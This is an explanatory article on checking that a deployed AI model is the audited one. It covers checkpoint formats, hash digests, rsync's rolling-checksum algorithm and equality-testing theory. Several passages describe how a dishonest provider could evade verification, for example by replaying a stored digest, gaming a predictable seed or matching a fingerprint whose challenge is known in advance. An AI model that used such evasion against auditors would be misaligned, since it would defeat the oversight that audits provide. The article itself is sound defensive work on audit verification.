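# Checking that a deployed AI model matches an audited one with rsync-style hash comparison

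## What it means for a deployed model to match an audited one

An audit of an AI model examines what the model can do and how safely it behaves. The auditor tests one particular copy of the model. A company, the provider, then uses a copy on its own servers to answer customers' requests, and outsiders usually cannot see which copy that is. If the two copies differ, the audit's findings may not hold for the model that people use. A verifier is anyone who wants to check whether the copies match, such as the auditor, a regulator or a customer.

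Comparing the deployed and audited models directly is awkward because their files are very large and often secret. Rsync, a file-copying program from the 1990s, could help because it finds the differences between files on two machines by exchanging short checksums of their pieces. Whether rsync or something simpler is suitable depends first on what "match" means.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open research question how to verify that the deployed version of a model is the one that was evaluated. An audit is useful to governments and customers only if they can connect its result to the running system, which is hard because developers restrict access to protect their intellectual property and security. The paper sketches a remedy in which the auditor puts a certificate of the evaluated system in a public registry, and a user later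 requests a certificate with each answer and compares the two. Any change to the system would make the certificates differ, but the paper notes that providers may change their models more often than auditors can examine them. Many mismatches would then come from routine updates, and a verifier who learned only that something had changed would want to know how much. This is the best reason to consider a method like rsync, which locates differences as well as detecting them.

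### What a checkpoint contains

A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights, and the audited checkpoint is the one the auditor evaluated. Developers arrange the weights in arrays called tensors and give each tensor a name that marks its place in the network.

Many public checkpoints use safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file in this format starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is readable text listing every tensor's name, number format, shape and position. The tensors' numbers fill the rest of the file without gaps.

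Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry from the header of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The tensor "h.10.ln_1.weight" holds 768 numbers in F32 format, which uses 32 bits (four bytes) per number. Its data begin at byte 223,154,176 and end just before byte 223,157,248, so they take up 3,072 bytes, or 768 times four. The whole model has 137,022,720 such numbers, so it needs about 548 MB.

Each weight takes up two bytes in BF16 and half a byte in INT4. Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save memory and cost, and it changes nearly all the weight data.

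Most current models are much bigger than GPT-2. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models on specially protected machines, measured 549 MB for Google's small Gemma 3 270M, 183 GB for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 554 GB for Kimi K2, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. The weights of Moonshot's later *Kimi K3* total roughly 1.6 TB, split into 96 files, most around 17 GB. Large checkpoints are nearly always split like this and come with smaller files. The listing for *Kimi K2.7 Code* has 64 weight files, an index, code that defines the network, and settings for the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads. A verifier who compares only the weight files will miss a change to the tokenizer, which could alter the model's behaviour considerably.

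The opposite error is also possible, because the same weights can be stored in different files. The safetensors format allows extra spaces at the end of the header and free-form notes inside it, so two files with identical weights can differ in their bytes. Converting the weights to another number format changes the bytes much more. *Why this model exists*, a model page hosted by FriendliAI, describes a copy of Kimi K2.7 Code that someone expanded from Moonshot's official INT4 release of about 595 GB into BF16, because the original was awkward to fine-tune or convert. The copy represents the same model in quite different bytes. A quantised file can also be the original rather than an inferior substitute, as with *Kimi K2 Thinking*, which Moonshot describes as a native INT4 model. If an audit report gives only a model's name, someone checking later therefore can't tell which files to look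 for.

### Hashes, digests and false matches

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, called the digest. The same input always gives the same digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits.

Changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of its SHA-256 digest. For example, the characters "0" and "1" differ by one bit in the usual computer encoding. The digest of "0" begins 5feceb66ffc86f38, and that of "1" begins 6b86b273ff34fce1. These openings differ in 29 of their 64 bits, close to the half expected for two random numbers, and the rest of the digest changes in the same way. Flipping one bit in a 554 GB checkpoint has the same effect on the digest as replacing the whole file, so a verifier who sees two different digests learns that the inputs differ, but not by how much.

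Equal digests are very strong evidence, but not proof, that two files are equal. There are far more possible files than possible digests, so some different files must share a digest, which is called a false match. With 32-byte digests, the chance that two unrelated files match by accident is one in 2^256, or roughly one in 10^77, which is small enough to ignore. False matches can also be deliberate. With a simple checksum, such as the sum of all the bytes, anyone can construct a second file with the same result. A cryptographic hash is a hash function for which finding two inputs with the same digest is infeasible, and SHA-256 was designed to be one.

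Many public models already come with digests. The Hugging Face page for *K2 / model-00002-of-00027.safetensors*, one part of an open model, gives the SHA-256 digest of a 4.86 GB file. Anyone who holds a copy can hash it and compare the 32-byte digests. A single file the size of Kimi K2 would be about 17 billion times larger than its digest, and a verifier could compare digests without seeing the weights.

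### The stored file, the loaded weights and the answer

Discussions of model verification often conflate three questions: whether the file on the provider's disk is identical to the audited checkpoint, whether the weights loaded on the provider's machines came from that file, and whether those weights produced the answer a particular customer received.

Comparing digests bears on the stored file. So does rsync, which also works on files.

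The weights a server loads can differ from the audited ones even when the stored file is correct. Serving software can convert them to a lower precision as the server reads them from disk into its processors' memory at startup. The file may also change after the check. Tinfoil decided against relying on signatures for its model files because verifying a signature shows only that the data were genuine at the moment of checking, and someone who controls the underlying machine could alter the disk afterwards. Tinfoil instead has the operating system check each piece of the file as the server reads it.

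Connecting the weights to an individual answer is even harder, since a provider may run many machines and several models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider under heavy load might send requests to a less busy variant of the model, perhaps without bad intent. A customer with a copy of the weights could try to catch this by running the same prompt themselves. Cai, Shi and colleagues tried this with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on 100 prompts, with the model always choosing its most probable next word. The text from the commercial services never exactly matched their own. They attributed this to small variations in how graphics processors calculate and to differences in the providers' software. They could not see which weights the services had loaded, so substitution remains a possible explanation in any given case,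 but a customer who relied on exact text comparison would clearly accuse many honest providers.

Some things that affect a model's answers fall outside all three questions. Providers usually add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. They may run filters that block certain requests or replies. They also choose sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. When Cai and colleagues gave three models from other developers a system prompt stating that they were LLaMA, from Meta, the models became much less reliable at naming their real maker, although their weights had not changed. Cai and colleagues also note that a high temperature, as well as a swapped model, can cause a poor benchmark result. For a safety audit, the filters may matter most. If the auditor tested a model behind a filter and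 the provider later removes it, the weights will still match. Reuel and colleagues list verifying that a provider has kept its filters in place as another open problem.

One can instead define a match by the answers. Cai and colleagues count a provider as honest if, for every prompt *x* that users might send, each possible answer *y* is as likely from the service as from the advertised model:

P_actual(*y* | *x*) = P_spec(*y* | *x*)

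This definition and a file comparison can disagree in either direction. If a provider runs the audited weights at an unexpected temperature, the deployment passes the file comparison but fails the test of answers. Re-saving the checkpoint with an extra note in the header makes the file comparison fail, even though the model's answers are exactly as likely as before. Neither definition suits every purpose, but the file comparison takes far less work, and its result does not depend on which prompts the verifier tries.

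### A documented mismatch: Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which Meta's own materials described as "optimized for conversationality". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the score had put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the public could not get the experimental version.

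Within days, LMArena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested model was customised (reproduced on 8 April in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also warned that neighbouring models' scores often differ only marginally.

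The case is an imperfect example, because a popularity ranking is very different from a safety audit and Meta had disclosed the difference between the models, if only in the small print. The Verge found no explicit breach of LMArena's rules, and a Meta spokesperson told the outlet that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later gave a harsher account, telling the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, adds that, by his own account, LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. Still, nobody disputes that Meta released a different model from the one that earned the score.

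The leaderboard's rules have since become stricter. The policy that LMArena published on 27 May 2025 did not require a provider to confirm that the tested and released models were the same. By 30 April 2026 the site, now called Arena, had added this requirement for models on early release. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the provider must confirm in writing that the early model is identical to the one it intends to release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two turn out to differ. The provider may still choose the system prompt. The policy does not require a digest to support the provider's written promise. For a model with public weights, supplying one would take very little work. Meta could have given LMArena the digests of the tested model's files, and anyone could have compared them with the download. That would have exposed the mismatch,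 provided that Meta had hashed the right files.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate substitution

How much a verifier can rely on that proviso depends on the provider. An honest provider may serve the wrong model by accident, because of a damaged copy, an outdated version or a bad setting. When early users of Llama 4 reported uneven quality, Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, gave this sort of explanation, saying that various services needed several days to get their set-ups right. Such a provider wants to find the fault too. It can hash its own files and report the result truthfully, so the check only has to catch accidents. If the digests differ, a tool that shows where the files diverge will help find the cause.

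A dishonest provider can save money by running a smaller or quantised model while charging customers for the full one, as Cai and colleagues describe. If the provider already knows the digest of the audited checkpoint, it can repeat that digest without hashing anything. A verifier can make this harder by sending a challenge, a fresh random value that the provider must include in the calculation, so that an old answer is useless. A correct reply then shows that the provider can still read the audited file, but not that it uses the file to answer customers. To establish that, the verifier needs evidence the provider does not control, such as a signed report from an enclave (a hardware-isolated computing environment) or statistical tests of the answers.

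Rsync is suited to checking honest providers, because its two machines cooperate to copy a file and each relies on the checksums the other sends. Nobody appears to have published a scheme that uses rsync to match a deployed model to an audited one. Reuel and colleagues discuss verifying audits with enclaves or with cryptographic techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights. They consider the computing overhead of both approaches a serious obstacle at scale.

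## How rsync finds differences between two distant files

Andrew Tridgell and Paul Mackerras, computer scientists at the Australian National University, released rsync in 1996. In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Algorithms for Sorting and Synchronization* (1999), Tridgell writes that he was frustrated by how long his modem took to send changed source files to other computers. The other computer usually already had an older version of the file. But diff, the standard program for listing the differences between two versions, has to read both. Tridgell could keep a copy of every old version and run diff on his own computer, but he found this inconvenient and error-prone.

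A verifier who wants to compare a provider's checkpoint with an audited one has much the same problem, with files thousands of times larger.

### The exchange in five steps

*The rsync algorithm* (Tridgell and Mackerras, 1996) describes an exchange between two machines on a slow link. The receiver has an old version of a file and wants the new version, which the sender has.

1. The receiver splits its old file into blocks of a fixed size. The last block may be shorter. Tridgell and Mackerras found that 500 to 1,000 bytes worked well for most purposes.
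2. For each block, the receiver calculates a 4-byte rolling checksum, which is cheap but weak, and a 16-byte strong hash. For the strong hash they used MD4, a cryptographic hash function from 1990.
3. The receiver sends this list of block checksums to the sender.
4. The sender searches the new file for stretches of data whose rolling checksum and strong hash both equal those of one of the receiver's blocks. A stretch can start at any byte of the file.
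5. The sender replies with instructions for building the new file. Each instruction either points to a block that the receiver already has or contains literal data, meaning bytes that the sender could not match.

The receiver then writes the new file from start to finish, copying blocks from its old file and filling the gaps with the literal data. The exchange takes one round trip.

The receiver's list contains only checksums, but the sender's reply contains raw pieces of its file. A provider with secret weights could therefore act as the receiver without handing over any of them. A verifier with its own copy of the audited checkpoint would act as the sender. It could stop after the fourth step, because it would already know which of the provider's blocks occur in the audited file. Rsync always continues to the fifth step because its purpose is to copy files.

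If a checkpoint is split into dozens of files, waiting for a reply after each one would waste time on a slow link, so rsync starts on the next file before it finishes the previous one. Tridgell tested this by sending 1,000 one-byte files over a dial-up connection with a delay of about 120 milliseconds. Rsync took 6.9 seconds, while the older programs took much longer: 351 seconds for rcp and 853 for ftp.

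Splitting a model into files also has a drawback, because rsync looks for a file's matching blocks only in the receiver's existing version of that file, which rsync's documentation calls the "basis file". If re-saving a checkpoint moved some tensors from one file to another, rsync would by default treat the moved weights as new data.

### A checksum that can slide along the file

The fourth step is difficult because the sender has to test a stretch of data starting at every byte of its file. Calculating a strong hash such as MD4 each time would take too long. Tridgell's 200 MHz Pentium could run MD4 at about 6 MB per second, so hashing a 5,000-byte stretch at every position in a 22.6 MB file would have taken more than five hours.

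The rolling checksum avoids most of this work. The sender calculates it at every position, but calculates the strong hash only where the rolling checksum matches. Tridgell first tried the first four and last four bytes of each block as the rolling checksum. This worked badly on archives with a regular structure, where many different blocks begin and end with the same bytes. A plain sum of all the bytes was no better, since it ignores their order. Mackerras suggested the version that rsync adopted, which is based on Adler-32, a checksum used in compression software.

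Call the bytes of the file X_1, X_2 and so on, each a number from 0 to 255. For the stretch from byte k to byte l, the checksum s has two parts, a and b:

a(k, l) = (X_k + X_{k+1} + … + X_l) mod M

b(k, l) = ((l − k + 1) X_k + (l − k) X_{k+1} + … + 1 · X_l) mod M

s(k, l) = a(k, l) + 2^16 · b(k, l)

"mod M" means the remainder after division by M, where M is 2^16 (65,536). The first part is the plain sum of the bytes. The second part gives the first byte the largest weight and the last byte a weight of one, so it depends on the order of the bytes. Each part fits into 16 bits, and s combines them into 32 bits.

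When a stretch of L bytes moves along by one byte, the sender can update both parts from their old values:

new a = (old a − departing byte + arriving byte) mod M

new b = (old b − L · departing byte + new a) mod M

The four bytes 3, 1, 4, 1 have the sum a = 9 and the weighted sum b = 4·3 + 3·1 + 2·4 + 1·1 = 24. If the next byte in the file is 5, moving along by one byte drops the 3 and adds the 5, giving 1, 4, 1, 5. The first rule gives a = 9 − 3 + 5 = 11, and the second gives b = 24 − 4·3 + 11 = 23. Calculating b from scratch also gives 4·1 + 3·4 + 2·1 + 1·5 = 23.

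The second rule works because every byte that stays in the stretch moves one place further from its end, so its weight rises by one. Subtracting the departing byte at its full weight removes it, and adding the new plain sum then counts each remaining byte once more and the new byte once. The weights also make b depend on the order of the bytes. Swapping the first two bytes of the original stretch, to give 1, 3, 4, 1, leaves a at 9 but lowers b from 24 to 22.

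An update takes three additions, two subtractions, one multiplication and a shift, whether the block is 500 bytes long or 500,000.

### Why one inserted byte does not spoil the comparison

In a simpler scheme, both machines would cut their files into blocks at the same positions and compare the blocks' hashes in order. Tridgell says that colleagues usually suggested something like this when he first described the problem. It works if someone has overwritten part of the file without changing its length, but fails if they have inserted a single byte near the start.

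Suppose the receiver has a file containing ABCDEFGHIJKL, split into the four-byte blocks ABCD, EFGH and IJKL. The sender's version has an extra X at the front. If the sender also splits its file every four bytes, it gets XABC, DEFG, HIJK and L. None of these matches a block in the receiver's file, so the sender would have to transmit the whole file.

With rsync, the sender first tests XABC and finds no match. It moves forward one byte and tests ABCD, which matches the receiver's first block. It then jumps to the end of that match and finds EFGH, followed by IJKL. It replies with the letter X and references to the three matching blocks.

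Similarly, adding a note to the header of a checkpoint in safetensors format can move every weight later in the file. Unless the shift is a whole number of blocks, a comparison at fixed positions will then show almost the entire file as changed. Rsync would find nearly all the weights intact in their new positions. If the weights have changed in place, as when a developer trains a model further and saves it in the same format, matching at any position has no advantage over comparing fixed blocks.

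Testing every position is practical only if the sender can quickly look up each checksum in a list that may have tens of thousands of entries. Tridgell and Mackerras used a three-level search for this lookup.

At the first level, the sender adds the two halves of the 32-bit rolling checksum to get a 16-bit number, so a stretch with a = 9 and b = 24 gives 33. It looks up this number in a table with 65,536 entries. Each entry is either empty or points to where the blocks with that number begin in the sorted list. If the entry is empty, none of the receiver's blocks can match, and the sender moves on by one byte.

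If the entry is not empty, the sender goes to the second level and searches the blocks listed under that number for one with the same full rolling checksum. It goes to the third level, where it calculates the strong hash of the stretch, only if it finds such a block. If the strong hashes also match, the sender treats the stretch and the block as equal.

This is fast when few blocks share an entry in the table. Tridgell calculated an average of about one block per entry for files up to roughly 4 GB, if the block size grows with the file. He expected much larger files to need a different arrangement. The individual files of a current checkpoint are around 17 GB, well above 4 GB.

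### The first tests

For their first test, Tridgell and Mackerras packed the source code of two versions of the Linux kernel, 1.99.10 and 2.0.0, into archives of about 24 MB each. Of the 2,441 files in the older version, 291 had been changed and 19 removed in the newer version, which also had 25 new files. They then updated one archive to the other using five different block sizes. In the results below, a false alarm is a stretch of data whose rolling checksum matched a block's but whose strong hash did not. The last column gives the total amount of data the sender wrote and read.

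| Block size (bytes) | Blocks matched | False alarms | File data sent (bytes) | Total traffic (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 64,247 | 948 | 5,312,200 | 7,261,442 |
| 500 | 46,989 | 64 | 1,091,900 | 2,263,290 |
| 700 | 33,255 | 22 | 1,307,800 | 2,143,910 |
| 900 | 25,686 | 24 | 1,469,500 | 2,119,562 |
| 1,100 | 20,848 | 21 | 1,654,500 | 2,186,042 |

Tridgell and Mackerras conclude that, with blocks larger than 300 bytes, rsync transferred only around 5% of the file. That figure counts only file data. The block checksums add 20 bytes per block, bringing the total to about 9% of the archive at best. This is roughly the size of the 2.1 MB list of differences that diff produced, even though rsync did not have both files on one machine. Rsync was also faster, taking about two minutes per run on a 50 MHz workstation, while diff took four.

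The run with 300-byte blocks sent about five times as much file data as the run with 500-byte blocks, even though smaller blocks should make matches easier to find. Tridgell and Mackerras do not explain why. The receiver's list had about 81,000 entries in the 300-byte run, more than a 16-bit number can represent, so a limit in the early program may be the cause.

False alarms only waste time, since the strong hash catches them. Tridgell and Mackerras put them at fewer than one per thousand true matches. Their counts roughly support this, but only for the larger blocks. The rate was about 1.4 per thousand with 500-byte blocks and 15 per thousand with 300-byte blocks. Even so, the rolling checksum clearly worked. A second, smaller test on 1.7 MB of source code for Samba, a file-sharing program, produced no false alarms.

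For his thesis, Tridgell used two much more similar versions of the Linux source, 2.0.9 and 2.0.10, and joined each version's files into a single file of about 22.6 MB. The diff between them was 4,566 bytes. He measured speedup as the size of the new file divided by the total bytes sent in both directions. The speedup was 90.57 with 3,000-byte blocks, 103.04 with 4,000, 111.20 with 5,000 and 107.52 with 6,000.

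At the best of these settings, rsync exchanged about 203,000 bytes, or less than 1% of the file. Nearly half of this was checksums for blocks that had not changed. The checksums took up about 20 times as much space as the diff list, and a verifier would have to transfer most of this checksum data even if the two files were identical.

Speedups were smaller for other kinds of data. Samba's developers had rearranged much of the source code between the two releases tested. Rsync can find blocks that have moved, which diff cannot, and the diff list was larger than both versions put together. But the new release also contained a lot of new material, and rsync's best speedup was only 1.57. For two compressed releases of the Netscape web browser, the best speedup was 2.27.

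Rsync is least useful when small changes are spread throughout a file. Tridgell converted the text of George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* from MS-DOS line endings to Unix ones, which removed one character from every line but left the words unchanged. With 700-byte blocks, rsync got a speedup of 0.99, slightly worse than sending the whole file. When he first reversibly rearranged both versions to group the affected characters together, the speedup rose to 27.1. Quantising a checkpoint changes its bytes far more thoroughly. If every block contains at least one changed byte, rsync finds no matches, which is hardly more informative than finding that two digests differ.

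### Choosing the block size

Small blocks need a long list of checksums, while with large blocks a single changed byte forces the sender to transmit a lot of unchanged data around it. Tridgell worked out the best compromise for a simple case. Suppose that a file is n bytes long and that the two versions differ in Q places, each of them shorter than a block and more than a block away from the next. With a block size of L bytes, the traffic has three parts:

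- The receiver sends 20 bytes of checksums for each of n/L blocks, which makes 20n/L bytes.
- Each difference spoils about one block, so the sender transmits roughly QL bytes of literal data.
- The sender refers to each of the remaining n/L − Q blocks with a 4-byte number, which makes 4(n/L − Q) bytes.

Leaving out a small fixed overhead, the total is

t(L) = 20n/L + QL + 4(n/L − Q) = 24n/L + Q(L − 4)

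The first term falls as the blocks grow and the second rises. The total is smallest where its rate of change, −24n/L² + Q, equals zero, and this gives

L = √(24n/Q)

Diff counted 20 changes between the two Linux versions in the thesis. With Q = 20 and n = 22.6 million, the formula gives a best block size of 5,205 bytes, close to the 5,000 that did best in the test. At this block size, t(L) equals 2√(24nQ) − 4Q, or about 208,000 bytes, compared with the roughly 203,000 that rsync used.

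The formula did badly on the Samba files because their many overlapping and rearranged changes broke its assumptions. It gave a block size of about 86 bytes, but 300 worked best. In practice, the block size does not need to be exact. On the Linux files, the speedup stayed above 90 for block sizes from 3,000 to 9,000 bytes. A user would not normally know Q in advance anyway, and the current program picks a block size based on the file's size.

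For a checkpoint the size of Kimi K2, 554 GB, with 20 small differences, the formula gives blocks of about 815,000 bytes and total traffic of about 33 MB, or 0.006% of the file. This is about a million times the size of a SHA-256 digest, but the extra data shows where the differences are. As the number of differences, Q, approaches zero, the best block size grows until one block covers the whole file. For two files that are probably identical, rsync's own method therefore sends the least data when it sends a single hash.

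Tridgell also considered the opposite extreme, in which the two files have nothing in common. The sender must then transmit the whole file, and the checksums save nothing. To keep the checksums below 1% of the file's size, the blocks must be at least 2,000 bytes long.

### The whole-file checksum

If two different blocks had the same rolling checksum and the same strong hash, the receiver would put the wrong data into its new file, and the error might go undetected.

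Tridgell estimated the risk of a false match for a worst case in which the rolling checksum filters out nothing. The sender then compares the strong hash at about n positions with each of n/L hashes from the receiver. If L grows in proportion to √n, this makes about n^(3/2) comparisons, each with a one in 2^128 chance of a false match. If a million computers each transferred a 1 GB file every second, the first failure would take about 10^11 years. The risk grows as n^(3/2), so a file 100 times as large has 1,000 times the risk.

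To remove this link with file size, Tridgell added another strong hash, covering the whole file. The sender calculates it while searching for matches and sends it at the end. The receiver calculates the same hash over the file it has built. If the two hashes differ, the machines repeat the exchange, using the faulty copy as the new starting point. They also mix a different number, called a seed, into every block's strong hash, so that the two blocks that wrongly matched are very unlikely to match again.

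A faulty copy can now go undetected only if the whole-file hashes also match by accident. Each attempt compares these hashes only once, so the chance of failure is about one in 2^128 regardless of file size. The million computers would run for about 10^25 years before a failure occurred.

These figures assume that ordinary files produce false matches no more often than random guessing would. Tridgell thought this reasonable, since otherwise people could use rsync to break codes. The figures do not cover deliberate attempts to build two pieces of data with the same hash. Tridgell knew that cryptographers considered MD4 weaker than some later designs, but judged the difference unimportant for rsync. He called MD4 "overkill" and thought a simpler, non-cryptographic function would have been enough. MD4 did help reassure sceptical users, who were told that a failed transfer would amount to cracking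 it.

With the whole file protected, the hashes of individual blocks could be much shorter, because a false match between blocks would now only require a second attempt. Tridgell calculated that if a 1% chance of a second attempt is acceptable, 2 bytes of strong hash per block are enough for files between 2 MB and 64 MB, and 5 bytes for files between 64 GB and 4 TB. Shorter hashes and a more compact way of listing consecutive matches raised the speedup on the Linux files from 111 to 185.

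This saving suits copying better than auditing. A short-hash match is only provisional evidence that two blocks are identical until the whole-file checksums agree. If two checkpoints differ, their whole-file checksums will never agree, so the verifier has to rely on the block hashes to identify which parts are unchanged. That would require full-length block hashes.

### What the program does today

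Before comparing any blocks, rsync by default runs a "quick check" (the manual's term) to select files whose size or modification time differs between the two machines. It skips the rest without reading their contents.

Comparing only file sizes and modification times is a sensible way to save time on backups, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about a model, because rsync may report nothing to update without reading any of the weights. Further training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so a checkpoint saved again in the same format will often be exactly the same size. Anyone who controls the file can set its modification time, and rsync's own --times option copies that time from one machine to another.

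The --checksum option makes rsync compare file contents. The sender reads all its files, the receiver reads those whose size matches the sender's copy, and rsync compares 128-bit checksums for each pair. According to the manual, this reading can slow things down significantly. This comparison is separate from the whole-file check that Tridgell added, which rsync runs after every transfer with or without --checksum.

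An honest provider and a verifier could use --checksum together with --dry-run, which changes nothing, and --itemize-changes, which lists what a real run would update. Rsync then marks a file with "c" if its checksum differs. This shows whether files differ, but not by how much. A dry run sends no file data, and according to the manual, its counts of matched and literal data are too small. When both files are on the same machine, rsync copies whole files instead of comparing blocks, unless the user tells it otherwise.

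MD4 is no longer the usual strong hash. In 2020 Wayne Davison, who then maintained rsync, added xxHash, a family of very fast hash functions without cryptographic strength. He announced this in *checksum feature request* (2020), where he also reported that the two machines could now agree on a hash function. They use the first one on the client's list that the server also supports. The manual's list, which does not include SHA-256, begins with three versions of xxHash, followed by MD5, MD4, SHA-1 and "none", which switches off the check on transferred data.

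Rsync does use SHA-256 to check users' logins to an rsync server. According to the release notes, version 3.2.7 added it and the longer SHA-512 for this purpose and put them at the top of the list of login hashes. The same version added SHA-1 to the bottom of the list for file contents, with the comment that it "tends to be overkill". The difference makes sense for a copying program, because a file checksum has to catch damaged data and the occasional accidental match, whereas a login check has to stop people who are trying to get in.

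The seed is 4 bytes long, and by default the server takes it from the current time. Tridgell introduced it to keep an accidental false match from recurring, but it resembles a verifier's fresh challenge. The default seed would make a poor challenge, because the provider may be running the server and can predict the time. The --checksum-seed option lets a user set the value, so a verifier could in principle choose a random seed and ask for new block checksums. However, the seed does not affect the whole-file checksum when that is an MD5 hash, so a provider could still look up an old answer for that checksum.

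Some parts of rsync do have to withstand attack, because its servers often accept connections from strangers. Tridgell (2026) announced version 3.5.0 on 12 August in *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*. The release fixed 33 catalogued security flaws, many of which could have let an attacker read or write files outside the permitted folders. One flaw was in the three-level search. A list in which very many blocks shared the same rolling checksum could keep the sender busy for an extremely long time, so rsync now limits how many such blocks it examines at each position. A user had reported this as a performance problem in 2021, but the developers recognised it as a security issue only later.

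## Theory: how little must be sent to know whether two files are equal

When two files are identical, rsync does best by sending a single hash. Communication complexity, the study of how much two parties must tell each other to solve a problem together, covers how short such a message can be. *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (Yao, 1979) set out the basic model. Two people each hold a number that the other cannot see, and they take turns sending single bits until they can work out some function of both numbers. Complexity is measured by the number of bits they send in the worst case. Some functions need very few bits. For example, if the first person sends one bit saying whether their number is odd, the second can work out whether the sum is odd.

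In the equality problem, two parties each hold a file of n bits and want to know whether the files are the same. Here, a verifier holds the audited checkpoint and a provider holds the deployed one. The example below uses a file of 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits, which is enough for 70 billion weights at two bytes each.

### The cost of certainty

If the answer must always be right and neither side uses randomness, the minimum communication needed to compare two n-bit files is exactly n + 1 bits, according to Pálvölgyi's *Communication Complexity* (2005). One side sends its whole file, and the other replies with one bit to indicate whether it matches.

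The proof is a counting argument. Suppose that some method never needs more than n − 1 bits. It then allows at most 2^(n−1) different conversations. But there are 2^n cases in which both people hold the same file, one for each possible file, so two different files, x and y, must lead to the same conversation.

Now suppose the verifier has x and the provider has y. Each chooses the next bit using only their own file and the bits sent so far, so the verifier behaves as if both files were x, and the provider as if both were y. Those two cases produce the same conversation, so this case produces it too, and the pair wrongly conclude that their files are equal. Also counting the conversations that end in "different" raises the minimum to n + 1.

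For the example file, complete certainty would mean sending all 140 GB.

### A fingerprint from a random number

Accepting a tiny chance of error lowers the cost enormously. Kalyanasundaram (2010), in *Randomized Communication Complexity*, gives a one-page proof that treats each file as a polynomial. Applied to a provider and a verifier, the method has four steps:

1. They agree on a prime number p between n² and 2n².
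2. The provider uses the bits of its file, a_0 to a_{n−1}, as the coefficients of a polynomial, A(x) = a_0 + a_1x + … + a_{n−1}x^{n−1}. The verifier does the same with the audited file to get B(x). They do all arithmetic modulo p, keeping only the remainder after division by p.
3. The verifier picks a random number r from 0 to p − 1 and sends it to the provider.
4. The provider replies with A(r), and the verifier compares it with B(r).

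If the files are equal, the two values always agree. If the files differ, A(x) − B(x) is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 that is not zero everywhere. Such a polynomial equals zero for at most n − 1 values of x. The verifier is misled only if r happens to be one of them, and there are at least n² equally likely choices of r, so

P(false match) ≤ (n − 1)/p < 1/n

For example, with p = 19, the four-bit files 1011 and 1100 give the polynomials A(x) = 1 + x² + x³ and B(x) = 1 + x. If the verifier picks r = 2, the values are 13 and 3, so the files must differ. If the verifier picks r = 4, A(4) is 81, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 19, and B(4) is also 5, so the files wrongly appear equal. The only other choices that produce a false match are 0 and 14. The chance of a false match is therefore 3 in 19, below the guaranteed limit of 1 in 4.

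If the values differ, the files certainly differ. The limit on the chance of a false match falls quickly as files get longer. The numbers r and A(r) each take about 2 log₂ n bits, so the exchange takes about 4 log₂ n bits. For the 140 GB file, log₂ n is about 40, so the two sides exchange roughly 160 bits, or 20 bytes, and the chance of a false match is less than one in a trillion. With a larger prime of 169 bits, they exchange about 42 bytes and the chance falls below one in 2^128.

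Pálvölgyi also describes a fingerprint that he credits to Rabin, Simon and Yao. The sender treats the whole file as one number, picks a random prime between n² and 2n², and sends the prime and the remainder when the number is divided by it. Two different files leave the same remainder only if the prime divides the difference between them, which is unlikely because that difference has few large prime factors. This method sends about as much data as the polynomial method, but is less convenient because it needs a new random prime for each check, whereas the polynomial method can reuse one.

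If both sides can already see the same random bits, the number of bits they must send no longer depends on the size of the file. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) attributes this result to Yao. Suppose they share a random string as long as the file. Each side adds up the bits of its file at the positions where the string has a 1, and the provider sends a single bit saying whether its sum is odd or even. If the files differ, the two sides' answers disagree half the time. *Amortized communication complexity of an equality predicate* (2012) gives the number of bits needed in general as about log₂(1/ε) for an error probability of ε, so sending 128 bits reduces that probability to about one in 2^128.

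But the two sides must first obtain the shared string. Pálvölgyi shows that they can choose one from a list agreed in advance, which adds only about log₂ n bits. He also proves that no method without shared randomness can use far fewer than log₂ n bits. For the 140 GB file, any such method with an error probability of at most one third needs about 35 bits.

A SHA-256 digest has 256 bits, which is more than these fingerprints need, but an auditor can publish it once and let anyone compare files against it for years. The polynomial method doesn't allow this because it is reliable only if the verifier picks r after both files are fixed. A provider that knew r beforehand could prepare a different file with the same value as the audited one. SHA-256 contains no secret, and still nobody knows how to find two files with the same digest.

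### Finding where two files differ

Detecting a mismatch and locating it can be separate steps. Suel, Noel and Trendafilov used one fingerprint per file to identify the files that had changed, then looked for differences only in those files (*Improved File Synchronization Techniques for Maintaining Large Replicated Collections over Slow Networks*).

Rsync does both jobs at once, which takes more traffic. With a single difference in the 140 GB file, Tridgell's block-size formula gives blocks of about 1.8 MB and total traffic of about 3.7 MB, roughly 115,000 times the size of a SHA-256 digest. Half of that traffic is the changed block itself. A verifier who only wanted to know which block had changed would not need the block's contents, but would still need about 1.5 MB of block checksums.

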